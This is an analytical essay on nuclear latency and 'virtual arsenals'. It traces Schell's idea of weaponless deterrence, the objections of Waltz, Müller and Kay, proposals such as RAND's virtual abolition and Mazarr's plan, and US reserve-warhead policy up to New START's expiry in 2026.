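# Latent capability and virtual arsenals as a middle path between deployment and abolition

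## From deployed weapons to abolition, and what lies between

Nuclear latency is the condition of a state that has the technology to make nuclear weapons but has not made them. Debates about nuclear disarmament usually set keeping weapons ready for use against abolishing them. Since 1946, strategists have worked on and off on a position in between, in which a state would give up its finished weapons but keep the parts, materials or plants it would need to make them again within a known time. This capability is called a virtual arsenal, and rebuilding the weapons from it is called reconstitution. Supporters hope that rivals could do without ready weapons and still discourage one another from cheating.

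India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and described it as peaceful. Two years later Thomas Schelling, an American economist who wrote on nuclear strategy, asked in an article whether India had the bomb. Schelling (2009) recalled his answer in *A world without nuclear weapons?*. By "having the bomb", he wrote, people meant having the experts, laboratories and equipment to produce one if the government decided to, and they perhaps did not care whether India had a finished weapon. He compared this to asking whether Switzerland has an army. It does not really have one, but "it could have one tomorrow if it decided today". A useful answer about nuclear weapons therefore has to be a schedule of how many weapons, of what explosive yield, a government could have ready, and how soon.

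Here is such a schedule for two invented states. State A has dismantled its arsenal, kept the parts of forty weapons, and runs a small plant that could make a few more. State B has never built a weapon but has a large civil nuclear industry.

| Time after the decision | Weapons ready, State A | Weapons ready, State B |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | 0 | 0 |
| 1 week | 10 | 0 |
| 1 month | 30 | 0 |
| 6 months | 40 | 0 |
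| 1 year | 40 | 5 |
| 3 years | 50 | 150 |

A treaty that counted only finished weapons would treat the two states alike, since neither has any on the day of the decision. But if both began building that day, State A would have its first weapon more than five months before State B. After three years, State B would have three times as many weapons as State A, so which is the stronger nuclear power depends on when they are compared.

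### Material, time and deterrence

The time needed to build a nuclear weapon depends mostly on the supply of fissile material, which is uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the readily split isotope that makes up less than 1% of natural uranium. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), gas centrifuges do this by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas at high speed; fuel for power reactors typically contains less than 5% uranium-235, and weapons use about 90%. Reactors turn some of their uranium into plutonium, which a reprocessing plant then separates chemically from the spent fuel.

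The early stages of enrichment take the most work. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235. If none of the seven is lost, a plant must remove 860 of the other atoms to reach 5% uranium-235, another 105 to reach 20%, about 23 more to reach 60%, and only about four more to reach 90%. A state with a large stock of 60% uranium has therefore done nearly all the work of enriching it to 90%.

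Studies that overlook fissile material produce odd rankings. Sagan (2010), in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, examined an index that the political scientists Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke had built from indicators such as metal production, electricity supply and car assembly. For 2001 the index placed Trinidad and Tobago above North Korea, which had already separated plutonium and would test a weapon five years later. In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear plants, said that some estimates gave 40 or more countries the know-how for a weapon, *if* they had the material. Sagan traced how Greenpeace repeated this as 35 to 40 countries able to build one within months.

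Breakout means leaving or breaking a ban by starting to build the forbidden weapon. The common measure, breakout time, covers only part of that work, estimating how long a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon. *Nuclear Latency is Not Nuclear Proliferation* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, puts that amount at 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Breakout time depends on the state's enrichment capacity and on how much uranium it has already enriched and to what level. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran limited both, so that Iran would have needed at least a year. By May 2025, Iran was far past those limits, and the US Defense Intelligence Agency put the time at "probably less than one week".

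Iran was more than a week away from a bomb because it still had to turn the uranium into metal, cast and machine it, and surround it with high explosive that would compress it evenly. A State Department official told the Congressional Research Service in 2022 that Iran would need about a year for these steps. General Mark Milley, then the most senior US military officer, said "several months" in 2023 and did not explain his assumptions. The one-week figure also leaves out secret plants, which the US government had judged Iran more likely to use than declared ones, and the work of turning a testable device into a warhead that fits on a missile. All these figures describe Iran before the United States and Israel bombed it in June 2025 and again from February 2026, with unclear effects on its ability to produce weapons.

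Estimates for the whole path, from a decision to a first weapon, are even less precise. Albert Wohlstetter and his colleagues estimated in 1977 that a state with fissile material in hand would need one year, a state with only a reactor and its spent fuel four years, and a state with no nuclear industry at least six. Sagan objects that such figures rest on American experience and assume that every government is as competent, united and hurried as the United States was. After the 1991 Gulf War, it emerged that Iraq had been much closer to a weapon than the CIA had estimated, despite the corruption and fear inside Saddam Hussein's programme. Sagan concludes that any general measure of latency is likely to be illusory. If he is right, each entry in Schelling's schedule should be a range, and a rival planning for the worst will assume the early end of it.

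A state would want such a schedule mainly for deterrence, which means discouraging an opponent from an act by making it expect to lose more than it would gain. Deterrence does not require superior strength. *The Art of Commitment* gives the example of Hungary in 1956, when Soviet troops put down an uprising and the West stayed out. In Schelling's account, the West held back because the Soviet Union was strong enough, and likely enough to fight, that Hungary did not seem worth the risk. The West did not think it would lose a war or suffer more from one than the Soviet Union would.

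A threat of retaliation does little to deter an opponent who can destroy the means of carrying it out. Survivability, a force's ability to remain usable after an attack, takes far more than a working bomb. In *From Testing to Deploying Nuclear Forces*, Jones (2000) regarded the May 1998 tests by India and Pakistan as only a first step if the two countries meant to deploy nuclear forces. To make its force survivable, the United States, for example, spaced its Minuteman missiles so that no single enemy weapon could destroy more than one. For a dormant arsenal, the plants, stored parts and skilled staff would all have to survive an attack.

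Crisis stability means that no side gains by acting first in a crisis. In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling described the worst confrontation as one in which each side thinks it can win by moving first and will lose by being slow. He later recalled that American planners drew two conflicting rules from this. Steps to raise readiness in a crisis should be invisible, to avoid alarming the enemy, but also so visible that an enemy who saw none could relax. On balance, the planners preferred as few such steps as possible. Reconstitution consists entirely of such steps, so most of the dispute about dormant arsenals concerns crisis stability.

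### The range from alert to knowledge

The ways of holding a nuclear capability form a range, from the quickest to use to the slowest.

1. Deployed on alert. Warheads sit on their missiles, and crews can launch within minutes of an order. The United States and Russia hold nearly all the weapons kept in this state.
2. Taken off alert. Warhead and missile stay together, but crews must first do something slow, such as fuelling the missile or removing a physical block on the launcher.
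3. Warheads stored apart. The warheads lie in a bunker, near the missiles or far away. Under proposals for "strategic escrow", international supervisors would watch over the store. The United States has long kept a reserve of warheads that it could put back on missiles, and the Clinton administration made this explicit policy in 1994.
4. Dismantled with parts kept. Technicians take the weapons to pieces and store the components. South Africa kept only the material: it dismantled the six weapons it had built in the 1980s and in 2002 still held between 450 and 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium under IAEA inspection.
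5. Production capacity only. The state has no weapon parts but can enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. RSIS lists Argentina, Brazil, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan among the states without nuclear weapons that enrich.
6. Knowledge only. The state has neither the material nor the plants, but it has scientists and engineers who understand the task.

Virtual arsenals belong mainly to the fourth and fifth forms, though Michael Mazarr, who edited a 1997 book on them, also counted missiles with their warheads removed. In *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (2010), Christopher Ford, a former US nonproliferation official, treats the range as continuous. He sees dismantling weapons as an extreme version of taking them off alert, with a longer wait before anyone can use them.

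A longer wait does not always make a force safer, and a country could be more exposed with its warheads in a bunker than with its missiles on alert. Schelling worried that separating warheads from missiles gives an enemy more ways to disable the force, since it can hit the missiles, the warhead stores, or whatever carries one to the other. Keeping warheads in a few central stores also gives up the dispersal that protected Minuteman, and inspections reveal where the stores are.

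"Abolition" can also mean several things. Ford lists six possible meanings of "zero" nuclear weapons. The mildest is a handful of weapons in a few countries, whose only practical use is as the core of a larger force. Zero could also mean that no state deploys weapons, that no state owns them, or that none exist but some states can still make them. More strictly, it could mean that inspectors suppress the technology too, or that nobody wants the weapons any longer. Two governments could sign a treaty promising zero with very different schedules in mind.

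A treaty can cover the first five forms because they are objects that inspectors can look for and count. Ford (2024), in *Nuclear “Latency” and its Discontents*, argues that nobody can erase knowledge from human minds, and that building from scratch would be vastly easier the second time because everyone now knows that it is possible. He calls true irreversibility an illusion. Schelling reached the same conclusion from history, noting that the world had no nuclear weapons in 1939 and that one government invented, produced and used them before the war was over. He added that enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator, so even a ban on objects could be evaded.

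By this argument, a treaty can lengthen the time a state needs to rearm but cannot make rearmament impossible. The United States took about five years to build its first two weapons, and a state stripped of its plants and material might again need years where it now needs weeks. Whether a longer delay would be safer is a separate question, and Schelling complained in 2009 that he had not seen anyone work it through.

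### Why a state is latent

Two states at the same point between deployment and abolition may have got there for different reasons, which Ford sorts into two tiers. In Tier One, a government deliberately keeps the means to rebuild its arsenal as a deterrent. Tier Two is a by-product of nuclear technology that also has civil uses. Any country with a large nuclear power industry and a way to make fissile material is latent in this sense, whatever its intentions, and Japan is the most cited example. Ford expects the two tiers to differ in running costs and perhaps in how they behave in a crisis. He concentrates on Tier One because it already forms part of American planning. In 2010, for instance, the Obama administration declared that restored weapons plants would allow it to hold fewer warheads in reserve.

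Hedging is a policy of keeping the weapons option open without taking it. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026), a study of Iran's conduct between 2023 and 2025, defines latency as a measure of capability, not intent, and describes hedging as "latency with intent," a phrase it takes from Wyn Bowen and Matthew Moran. In *Never Say Never Again*, Ariel Levite set out to explain why the dozens of nuclear powers forecast in the 1960s never appeared, and he counted hedging among the courses states had taken instead of building weapons. A hedging state can use either of Ford's tiers. It may build an enrichment plant to gain the option, or build one for fuel and later refuse to give it up because of the option.

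It is therefore hard to tell from outside whether a state with centrifuges is hedging. The political scientist Vipin Narang identifies what he calls hard hedgers by several signs: the ability to make weapons-grade material, theoretical work on weapons, work on delivery vehicles, and open debate in mainstream politics about getting the bomb. Iran showed all of them. It was also a threshold state, one that could build a weapon soon after deciding to, though *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* concedes that there is no agreement on where the threshold lies. Sagan warns against assuming too much purpose in such cases, since some governments are undecided, and their scientists, soldiers and ministers want different things from the same programme.

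Deliberate latency goes by several names. Ford prefers "countervailing reconstitution", meaning that a state keeps a production capacity so that it can answer another state's breakout with weapons of its own. The writer Jonathan Schell called nearly the same idea "weaponless deterrence", arguing in 1984 that the shared ability to rebuild could discourage anyone from rebuilding first. Ford's term describes the capacity, while Schell's describes the effect he hoped it would have.

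A dormant arsenal may not be stable. Schelling, who gave the idea a precise definition, expected the first serious crisis to send every former nuclear power hurrying to rebuild before the others. It is also unclear whether dormancy would work for anything besides nuclear weapons. Fissile material is hard to make and can be weighed, so outsiders can at least estimate how long a state would need to rebuild its nuclear arsenal. If a state could rebuild some other dangerous capability from knowledge alone, its rivals would have very little evidence on which to base such an estimate.

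## The argument that the ability to rebuild can deter

Jonathan Schell, a staff writer at *The New Yorker*, published *The Fate of the Earth* in 1982, describing what a nuclear war would do to human life. Readers complained that it offered no way out. In a Library of America interview about Schell's work, the historian Martin J. Sherwin described *The Abolition* (1984) as the reply to that complaint.

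The central idea of Schell's argument in *The Abolition* (1984) came from his earlier book. McFarlane (1984), in a review also titled *The Abolition*, explained the idea in terms of time. Humanity cannot forget how to make nuclear weapons, but if every warhead were taken off its launcher, annihilation would be as far away as the time needed to put the warheads back. If technicians then took the weapons apart, that time would grow to months or years. Schell added in the 1984 book that this is also the time a disarmed state would need to recover its means of retaliation. If that time is short, he reasoned, the state gives up little security by disarming.

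His argument has four premises:

1. Nobody can erase the knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons.
2. If one state rearms, the states it threatens will use that knowledge to rearm too.
3. Once they have done so, the first state has gained nothing.
4. A government that can see this coming will not start.

He concluded that a ban on nuclear weapons could hold without a world government to enforce it.

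In passages that Ford quotes, Schell wanted the treaty to permit and regulate "considerable preparations for the manufacture of nuclear arms", with each state at an agreed level of readiness to rearm. As Perkovich and Acton (2009) describe the plan in *Abolishing Nuclear Weapons*, the nuclear powers would keep stocks of fissile material, trained workers and production plants, and could make weapons again within weeks. In such a world, Schell wrote, "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint, equation would deter equation."

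Earlier plans for abolition required a strong international body. The Acheson-Lilienthal report of 1946, an American proposal, would have put the world's dangerous nuclear plants under an international authority, but nothing came of it. Schell looked for a method that did not depend on a world government, "which the world shows virtually no interest in founding". In his plan, each nation would keep to the ban because it knew that nobody would profit from a breakdown. Solly Zuckerman, a former chief scientific adviser on defence to the British government, reviewed Schell's book in The New York Review of Books in June 1984 and reduced its message to "agree to agree". The summary was unfair because it left out the ability to rebuild, which Schell thought would make the agreement hold.

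Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist with a very different outlook, had already made part of the case in 1960. He wrote that a mobilisation base could be especially valuable under an arms control agreement, because a government thinking of cheating would have to expect a fast build-up in reply. A mobilisation base is the plants, designs and trained staff from which a country can quickly expand its forces. In a later book Kahn called this penalty "very credible" to any Soviet leaders who weighed what they would gain and lose by breaking a treaty, as long as the base was effective. In 1990 two defence consultants, Ted Gold and Rich Wagner, applied the idea to weapons research, which they wrote "casts a long shadow forward".

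But Kahn wanted the base to back up treaties between states that still had weapons. He thought complete disarmament would be "absolutely dependent upon there being a zero rate of violation". If two rivals have 1,000 warheads each and one hides 20 more, it gains a 2% lead, but if both have agreed to have none, the same 20 warheads give it a monopoly. Schell trusted the ability to rebuild to correct such a monopoly, while Kahn trusted it to correct a small lead between armed states.

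### Knowledge alone is slow

Hardly anyone disputes that the knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons is permanent. Schell (1998) observed in *The Gift of Time* that magazines now published the secret of the bomb, which a few governments had once held.

How much the ability to rebuild helps deterrence depends on how fast a state can turn knowledge into weapons. In October 1984 a reader, John Clarke, complained in The New York Review of Books that Zuckerman had ignored Schell's argument. In Clarke's restatement, a disarmed country could rearm in about a month. Zuckerman replied that the nuclear powers would not dismantle their weapons in any case, partly because a country that had got rid of them all could not possibly rearm that fast. He did not explain why. He would be right about a country that had also given up its fissile material and its plants, but the countries in Schell's plan keep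 both.

In the weeks that would matter in a crisis, deterrence would depend mostly on plants, material and practised staff, all of which a government can lose or give up. "Equation would deter equation" is therefore true only between rivals that can wait. Perkovich and Acton add that part of the knowledge is a manual skill, such as machining components to the necessary quality, which will die out if nobody trains successors.

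### Whether the other states would rebuild

Schell assumed that a state's rivals would answer its rearmament with "a response in kind". Because they would have to be physically able to do so, he required that no first strike could destroy a country's capacity to rearm. He also expected the balance between disarmed states to be simpler than the Cold War balance. Ford thinks the opposite is more likely, because many states would each have to keep pace with several possible enemies, separately and in combination.

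The rivals must also be willing to acknowledge a violation. David Kay, an American who led weapons inspections in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, doubted that governments would want to know about one. He wrote that the verification process "is often twisted to avoid finding violations", because a confirmed violation forces leaders to choose between unpleasant options such as rearming, damaging an important relationship or going to war. Between the world wars, he recalled, Allied inspectors ignored evidence that Germany was breaking the Treaty of Versailles. In the 1990s American officials ignored Chinese exports that helped other countries' weapons programmes. Under a system of virtual arsenals, a finding of cheating would oblige the other states to consider building nuclear weapons again, and Kay expected them to go to great lengths to avoid such a finding.

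Peter Wilson, another analyst of virtual arsenals, had a similar worry about the decision to rebuild. If restarting American weapons production would set off nuclear programmes around the world, he asked, what president would do it for anything less than the most extraordinary threat? Philip Zelikow suggested that a violator might threaten to use biological weapons against any state that began to rebuild.

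A treaty could try to remove the hesitation by making the response automatic, but Perkovich and Acton think powerful states would refuse. Governments would fear being falsely accused, and they would not want to commit their armed forces in advance to a dangerous confrontation. They would also fear retaliation from an economically strong violator. They would therefore insist on deciding case by case, which takes time.

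The delay lengthens the advantage window, the time during which the first state to rebuild has weapons and its rival has none. Suppose two states could each make a first weapon in 30 days, and one starts in secret. If the rival notices on the first day and follows at once, both have a weapon on day 30 and there is no window. If inspectors report the work only on day 20, and the rival's government then spends 25 days disputing the report, the rival starts on day 45 and has its weapon on day 75. The violator has had the only nuclear weapons since day 30, a window of 45 days.

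Kay's examples involve ambiguous evidence or violations that governments could tolerate for a while, so they do not show that rivals would never respond. Germany's neighbours did eventually rearm, though years late. If a state tested a weapon or threatened someone with it, there would be little doubt that it had broken out. Achilles Zaluar, a Brazilian diplomat who contributed to the volume edited by Perkovich and Acton, expected other states to respond to the first breakout with their own and restore deterrence. Schell's premise that rivals would rearm is therefore plausible for an open breakout but much weaker for a secret one, which a government that intends to cheat will probably choose.

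### What a violator could gain first

The international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz rejected Schell's slogan about factories. "Only the products of factories can serve as instruments of deterrence," he wrote in Mazarr's 1997 book, in a passage that Ford quotes. He called Schell's version "deterrence one step removed". A state with only a weapons plant can threaten to build weapons, but it must build them before it can threaten to destroy an attacker's cities.

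Waltz's claim is too strong as a general rule. Schell needed the plants to discourage other states from building weapons, which is easier than discouraging them from attacking. A government that wants weapons only for the lead they would give it has a reason not to begin if it expects its rival's plants to cancel that lead within weeks.

Waltz's example of seized territory is more damaging. During the Cold War, NATO planners worried about a "Hamburg grab", in which Soviet forces would quickly take the West German city and then stop. He applied the scenario to a world of virtual arsenals. An aggressor breaks the ban and seizes territory before its opponents have rebuilt their weapons. The opponents then rebuild, as Schell predicted, and both sides have nuclear weapons again. But to take the territory back, the victim would have to risk a nuclear war that would destroy far more than the territory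 is worth, so the aggressor keeps it.

In this example the aggressor still profits after its rivals rearm, and the restored nuclear balance protects its conquest. Schell had written that the task was to "preserve the political stalemate", or freeze the status quo. Zuckerman asked in The New York Review of Books whose status quo he meant. By Waltz's account, it would be whichever one existed when the victim finished rebuilding, which gives an aggressor a strong reason to seize territory before then. In interviews with Ford, staff at the American weapons laboratories likewise feared that an aggressor would time a short attack to end before the victim could rebuild.

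In Schell's defense, strategists invented the Hamburg grab when both superpowers had thousands of weapons, so ready arsenals do not remove the problem either. Ford takes it partly as a sign that nuclear deterrence is generally weak against small-scale aggression. Even so, an aggressor who faces ready weapons must consider that the victim might use them during the attack. If the victim has only the plants to build them, the aggressor can rule that out for the first few weeks, when the victim would have to stop the attack with conventional forces. Schelling and Kahn most feared a further danger, that the first state to rebuild would use its lead to attack its rival before the rival caught up.

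Schell's partial answer to the problem of the window was missile defence. A state that had built weapons in secret would have a small, untested force. Its neighbours could meet this with a large, fully tested defensive system, deployed openly because the treaty would allow defences. The violator could then do less with its monopoly. Keith Payne, a long-standing advocate of missile defence, argued along the same lines.

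A violator can also have missile defences. Its opponents would have only a few weapons when they began to rebuild, and a modest shield might stop them. Other analysts therefore thought that a system of virtual arsenals might have to ban defences. The German political scientist Harald Müller suggested limiting them instead, so that no country could stop the combined missiles that the rest of the world could rebuild. This works only if a violator believes that the others would combine their forces, so the argument again depends on their willingness to act.

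Some governments also would not see a rival's rearmament as a punishment. Ford gives the example of a country that fears a neighbour's much stronger conventional army. That army is far less of a threat if both countries have nuclear weapons than if neither does, so the warning that the neighbour will rearm does not discourage the weaker country. The same holds for a government that wants the bomb to deter chemical or biological attack. A government that wants it for prestige might even gain prestige when larger powers rearm in response. Ford noted in 2010 that writers on reconstitution had paid little attention to such motives. Yet fear of a stronger conventional power is among the most common reasons for wanting nuclear weapons.

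### Protecting an ally with weapons that do not exist

Extended deterrence is one state's promise to protect an ally with its own nuclear weapons. The United States has made this promise to its NATO allies, Japan and others, and would have to replace or reinterpret it if the weapons were gone.

Waltz thought that virtual arsenals could not deter attacks on a country's allies. He pointed out that even when the United States had many thousands of warheads, many people doubted that it would use them on an ally's behalf, and American officials worried constantly about whether anyone believed them. He considered deterrence by latent weapons "shaky" even for a country's own territory, and thought that nobody would believe in it at all as protection for allies.

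Sidney Drell and Raymond Jeanloz, two American physical scientists who advised their government on nuclear weapons, disagreed in a 2010 conference paper that Ford discusses. They argued that a state unable to build nuclear weapons could gain a means of response by allying itself with a former nuclear power that had kept the ability, an arrangement they called "plausible and effective". They also believed that modern tunnelling could put the former nuclear power's facilities deep enough underground to make a successful surprise attack much less likely. If so, an enemy could not eliminate this protection by bombing a few plants. But they added that it was not yet clear whether a world without nuclear weapons could be strategically stable.

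Which of them is right depends on what threatens the ally. An army that can overrun a small country in ten days will have finished before the protector has a single warhead, so in that case Waltz's pessimism seems justified. A neighbour's secret weapons programme develops over months, which gives the protector time to rebuild. In one respect the dormant promise may be easier to believe than the old one. Launching nuclear weapons for an ally would have invited the destruction of the protector's own cities, while the first step in keeping a dormant promise is to reopen a factory. But reopening it could also end the ban for everyone, and a government might hesitate to do that for another country's sake.

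If allies do not believe the promise to protect them, they may build weapons of their own. Perkovich and Acton thought that virtual arsenals with a lead time of weeks might prevent this, but were unsure whether those with a lead time of months would.

### The people who would keep the arsenals

In his contribution to the volume by Perkovich and Acton, Müller argued that virtual arsenals were a bad idea as the permanent end point of disarmament. His main objection was that governments that stayed ready to rebuild would go on thinking of nuclear war as something that could happen at any time. This would stop the great powers from reaching a relationship in which war between them was unthinkable, and he regarded such a relationship as the real condition for abolition.

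Müller also pointed out that a virtual arsenal needs people to maintain the plants and train the staff. Judging by past and present nuclear establishments, he expected these people to ask for more money and shorter rebuilding times, and probably to favour a return to real weapons. Perkovich and Acton likewise expected the weapons laboratories and their political patrons to press for keeping extensive facilities, whatever the strategic merits.

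This objection bears on Schell's premise that a government will not start rearming if it foresees its rivals' response. He treated each state as a single decision-maker. In Müller's account, each state contains an organisation whose budget and standing depend on the danger of rearmament, and the government would consult that organisation's experts in a crisis. Their advice might be sound, but they would have an interest in concluding that the other side was about to rearm.

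Müller was willing to consider virtual arsenals as "a transitory stage on the way to a more genuine zero", as long as there was a clear plan from the start for dismantling them too. He saw no need to settle the final stage now, because disarmament would take a generation or more, and the fears that make virtual arsenals attractive today might be gone by the end of it. His example of unforeseen change began in 1986, when the Soviet Union agreed for the first time to admit foreign observers to its military manoeuvres. Experts recognised an important change, he wrote, but none predicted that the process would end in the unification of Germany.

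If the keepers are as influential as Müller expects, they will resist the plan to close their plants, and the temporary stage in his compromise may last indefinitely. He seems to have become more worried about this. In a 2010 paper he called virtual arsenals a "precarious interim position" that might "undo the whole project" of a world without nuclear weapons.

Some supporters of disarmament disliked Schell's plan because it kept the policy of deterrence. McFarlane, writing for a peace movement newspaper, was disappointed to find this in a book about abolition. Non-nuclear states could also object that the plan was unfair, since the former nuclear powers would keep an advantage that the others had never had. Perkovich and Acton thought states might accept this for a limited period, as they might accept reductions from thousands of weapons to hundreds.

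### Schell's later position

Schell's emphasis shifted in the following decades. In 1984 he had presented weaponless deterrence as "an extension of the doctrine of deterrence". By the time he wrote *The Gift of Time*, the Soviet Union had collapsed and he thought abolition had become a realistic goal. In that book he attacked deterrence itself, asking whether the doctrine would now be "discredited as logically absurd and morally bankrupt" or recommended to every country in the world. The book's introduction does not mention weaponless deterrence.

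By 2009 Schell was relying mainly on political agreement. In *The Power of Abolition*, his response to Perkovich and Acton, he imagined all the nuclear powers committing themselves to abolition and then putting moral, political, economic and even military pressure on any country that held out. He reserved rearmament for the one case in which pressure would fail. If a great power such as Russia broke the agreement, he wrote, neither the United States nor anyone else could do anything to stop it except return to nuclear weapons.

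Schell's essay does not mention Waltz or Müller, but parts of it bear on their objections. Schell accepted that nations could never entirely lose their latent capacity, so he wanted disarmament to continue with steps "below zero" after the last weapon was gone, ending in a law that made possession a crime against humanity. This is close to Müller's view that a dormant arsenal should be a temporary stage. Schell's general answer to objections like Waltz's, about the dangers of a disarmed world, was to compare those dangers with the present ones. Israel, for example, would run real risks by giving up its arsenal, but keeping it gives its neighbours a reason to acquire their own. The comparison is fair, but it cannot settle whether the ability to rebuild deters anyone.

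### When the argument works

Schell's premise about knowledge is true, but it supports deterrence over weeks only if states also keep the material, the plants and the people. His premise that rivals would rearm probably holds when the violation is obvious and their plants have survived. If the violation is hidden, the premise holds only if governments are willing to act on incomplete evidence, and the record before 1939 gives little reason to expect that.

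The premise that the violator gains nothing is the weakest of the four. It holds for a state that wants only an advantage over disarmed rivals and cannot use that advantage before they rearm. It is more likely to hold if rivals can rearm quickly, or if their conventional forces can stop a quick seizure of territory. But even the fastest rearmament would not deter a state that would rather have nuclear weapons on both sides than face a larger army without them. To give up that option, the state would need a settlement with its neighbour or a protector it trusted.

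Where these conditions are met, a calculating government has good reason not to start, though Müller's keepers may advise it differently. Schell was also right that this doesn't require a world government, but the great powers must agree on what counts as a violation and respond quickly when they find one. He wrote in 2009 that a ban could not begin or last without agreement among the great powers.

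## Designs for a virtual arsenal and the conflict between inspection and protection

Schell wanted a treaty to define how ready each state could be to rearm. Negotiators would have to settle what each state could keep, how many weapons it could rebuild and how quickly, and which states could keep anything. Four proposals made between 1990 and 2010 differ on these points, and two would leave some finished weapons in place.

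In 1990 the defence consultants Ted Gold and Rich Wagner recommended small standing forces backed by a strong industrial base. Their proposal covered all kinds of weapons. Engineers would develop a new system until it was a set time away from deployment, then hold it there. Gold and Wagner called this a "virtual deployment". They thought a government should treat the proven ability to make a weapon as "a product in its own right", worth paying for even if no weapon followed.

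The next proposal came out of crisis exercises at RAND, an American research institute. Millot, Molander and Wilson (1993), in *"The Day After..." Study*, reported to the US Air Force on four sets of exercises. The 239 participants, mostly officials, officers, congressional staff and defence analysts, worked in small teams as advisers to an imaginary president facing nuclear use abroad. Some came to favour what the report calls "virtual abolition". They doubted that the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises five nuclear powers and forbids the weapons to its other members, could last, because so many states thought it illegitimate. They reasoned that if the large nuclear powers gave up all but a handful of weapons, fewer states would want their own. The large powers could then isolate the holdouts and, if necessary, disarm them with conventional forces.

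Under virtual abolition, each major power would keep a few weapons to deter a nuclear attack on its homeland and a large production capacity to deter breakout. Roger Molander and Peter Wilson wrote elsewhere in 1993 that this capacity should be able to restore many hundreds of weapons, or even one or two thousand, within months. Millot and colleagues chose the participants in their exercises deliberately and claimed no statistical weight for the results, which show only that the idea had a following in Washington. Most participants found the chain of assumptions behind virtual abolition hard to accept.

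Michael Mazarr's plan of 1995 and 1997 would have taken every weapon out of service but kept the parts closer to readiness. States would store missiles, guidance sets, fissile material and warheads separately, and could reassemble a few dozen weapons within days or weeks. Sidney Drell and Raymond Jeanloz, writing in 2010, started from a world without nuclear weapons, where former nuclear powers kept the means to rebuild them in deep, scattered sites.

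The table follows Ford's account of the proposals, together with the RAND report. A dash means that Ford reports no figure or rule.

| Proposal | What states keep | Weapons that could return | How soon | Who may hold the capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold and Wagner (1990) | A small standing force, and systems held just short of deployment | — | A set time, chosen for each system | — |
| RAND (1993) | A handful of weapons, and plants to make more | Many hundreds, perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 | Months | The United States and other major powers |
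| Mazarr (1995, 1997) | Missiles, guidance sets, fissile material and warheads, stored apart | A few dozen | Days or weeks | The present nuclear powers |
| Drell and Jeanloz (2010) | No weapons; buried and scattered means of rebuilding | — | — | Former nuclear powers, which could also protect allies |

Wilson later suggested limiting deliberate programmes to the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, though he thought the Council itself might grow.

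The longer a state would need to reassemble its weapons, the less often inspectors have to visit. If they visit a storage site every 30 days, a state that needs 10 days can start just after one visit and finish 20 days before the next. If it needs 180 days, inspectors will have come at least five times before it finishes. RAND's plan, under which reassembly takes months, would therefore allow periodic visits, while Mazarr's, under which it takes days, would require inspectors or sensors on site all the time.

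The few weapons that RAND would leave in place also address Kahn's fear that a cheat could gain a monopoly. If two rivals each keep 50 warheads and one hides another 20, the cheat has a serious 40% lead, but its rival can still retaliate. A monopoly remains possible under the plans of Mazarr and of Drell and Jeanloz. Millot and colleagues saw a danger in their own version too, because an ambitious state might be more willing to challenge a rival with a few dozen ready weapons than one with today's thousands.

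### The American reserve

The United States already does part of this. Under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, it began to shrink its deployed force while keeping a large reserve. By 1993 RAND's analysts thought that "something like a unilateral version of virtual abolition" might be under way. The 1994 Nuclear Posture Review, a periodic statement of nuclear policy, named the approach "lead and hedge". The United States would lead in making reductions and hedge in case conditions worsened. It would store warheads and keep missiles and bombers with room to reload them. Without that room, the stored warheads would be of little use in a crisis.

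The reserve insures against two dangers. Ford, speaking for the US government in 2007, named an unexpected change in world politics and a technical fault in a warhead or its delivery system. If engineers found a flaw in one type of warhead, the military could replace it with another type from storage, regardless of what rivals were doing.

In 2008 the Bush administration explained that the country kept a large stock of old warheads partly because it could not produce new ones. For insurance, the administration planned to rely over time on a "responsive" system of laboratories and plants that could design and make weapons when needed, which would let it keep fewer in storage. The Obama administration's 2010 review adopted the same reasoning. Over sixteen years, American policy had moved a long way from storing weapons towards relying on the ability to make them.

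The plants of that time could not have contributed much. Ford reported in 2010 that the government planned for the Los Alamos weapons laboratory to be able to make between 20 and 80 pits (the plutonium cores of warheads) a year. At the top rate, making 1,000 new pits would take twelve and a half years, while RAND's target was months. The government could save time by reusing pits from dismantled weapons, but then it would be relying on storage again.

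Keeping warheads in reserve also requires factories. In the 1990s the government moved production of neutron generators, devices that help start the chain reaction, from a plant in Florida to Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico. Partway through the move, planners realised that returning reserve warheads to service would require many more generators than the active force used. Sandia had planned to put its design staff and factory floor together, but it had to redesign its production and separate them. It could make at most about 1,500 generators a year, compared with the roughly 3,000 the Florida plant had usually made.

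New START, which expired on 5 February 2026, was the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and did not count those in storage. In July 2024 the US Department of Energy reported that the whole American stockpile held 3,748 warheads as of September 2023, about 2,200 more than the treaty limit, although the stockpile includes some short-range bombs that the treaty never covered. Russia publishes no comparable figure.

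How many of those warheads could return to service depends on how much spare room the missiles have. The Minuteman III was built to carry three warheads but carried one in the treaty's last years. Albertson (2025), in *Life After New START*, argued that the treaty's terms had left the United States well placed to expand. It could load warheads from the uncounted reserve and restore launchers it had removed from the count, such as missile tubes on submarines. Both would take time and money, and Albertson doubted that the number of deployed weapons could rise before the treaty ran out. He expected a slow build-up over a decade.

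The government had begun to consider using this capacity before the treaty ended. Vipin Narang, by then a senior Pentagon official, said the department was exploring ways to add launchers or warheads on land, at sea and in the air. The reason was the growth of China's arsenal together with Russia's. The reserve that made deep cuts acceptable in 1994 is now the quickest way to reverse them, as a hedge is meant to be. A rival can therefore never fully rely on a reduction backed by a reserve.

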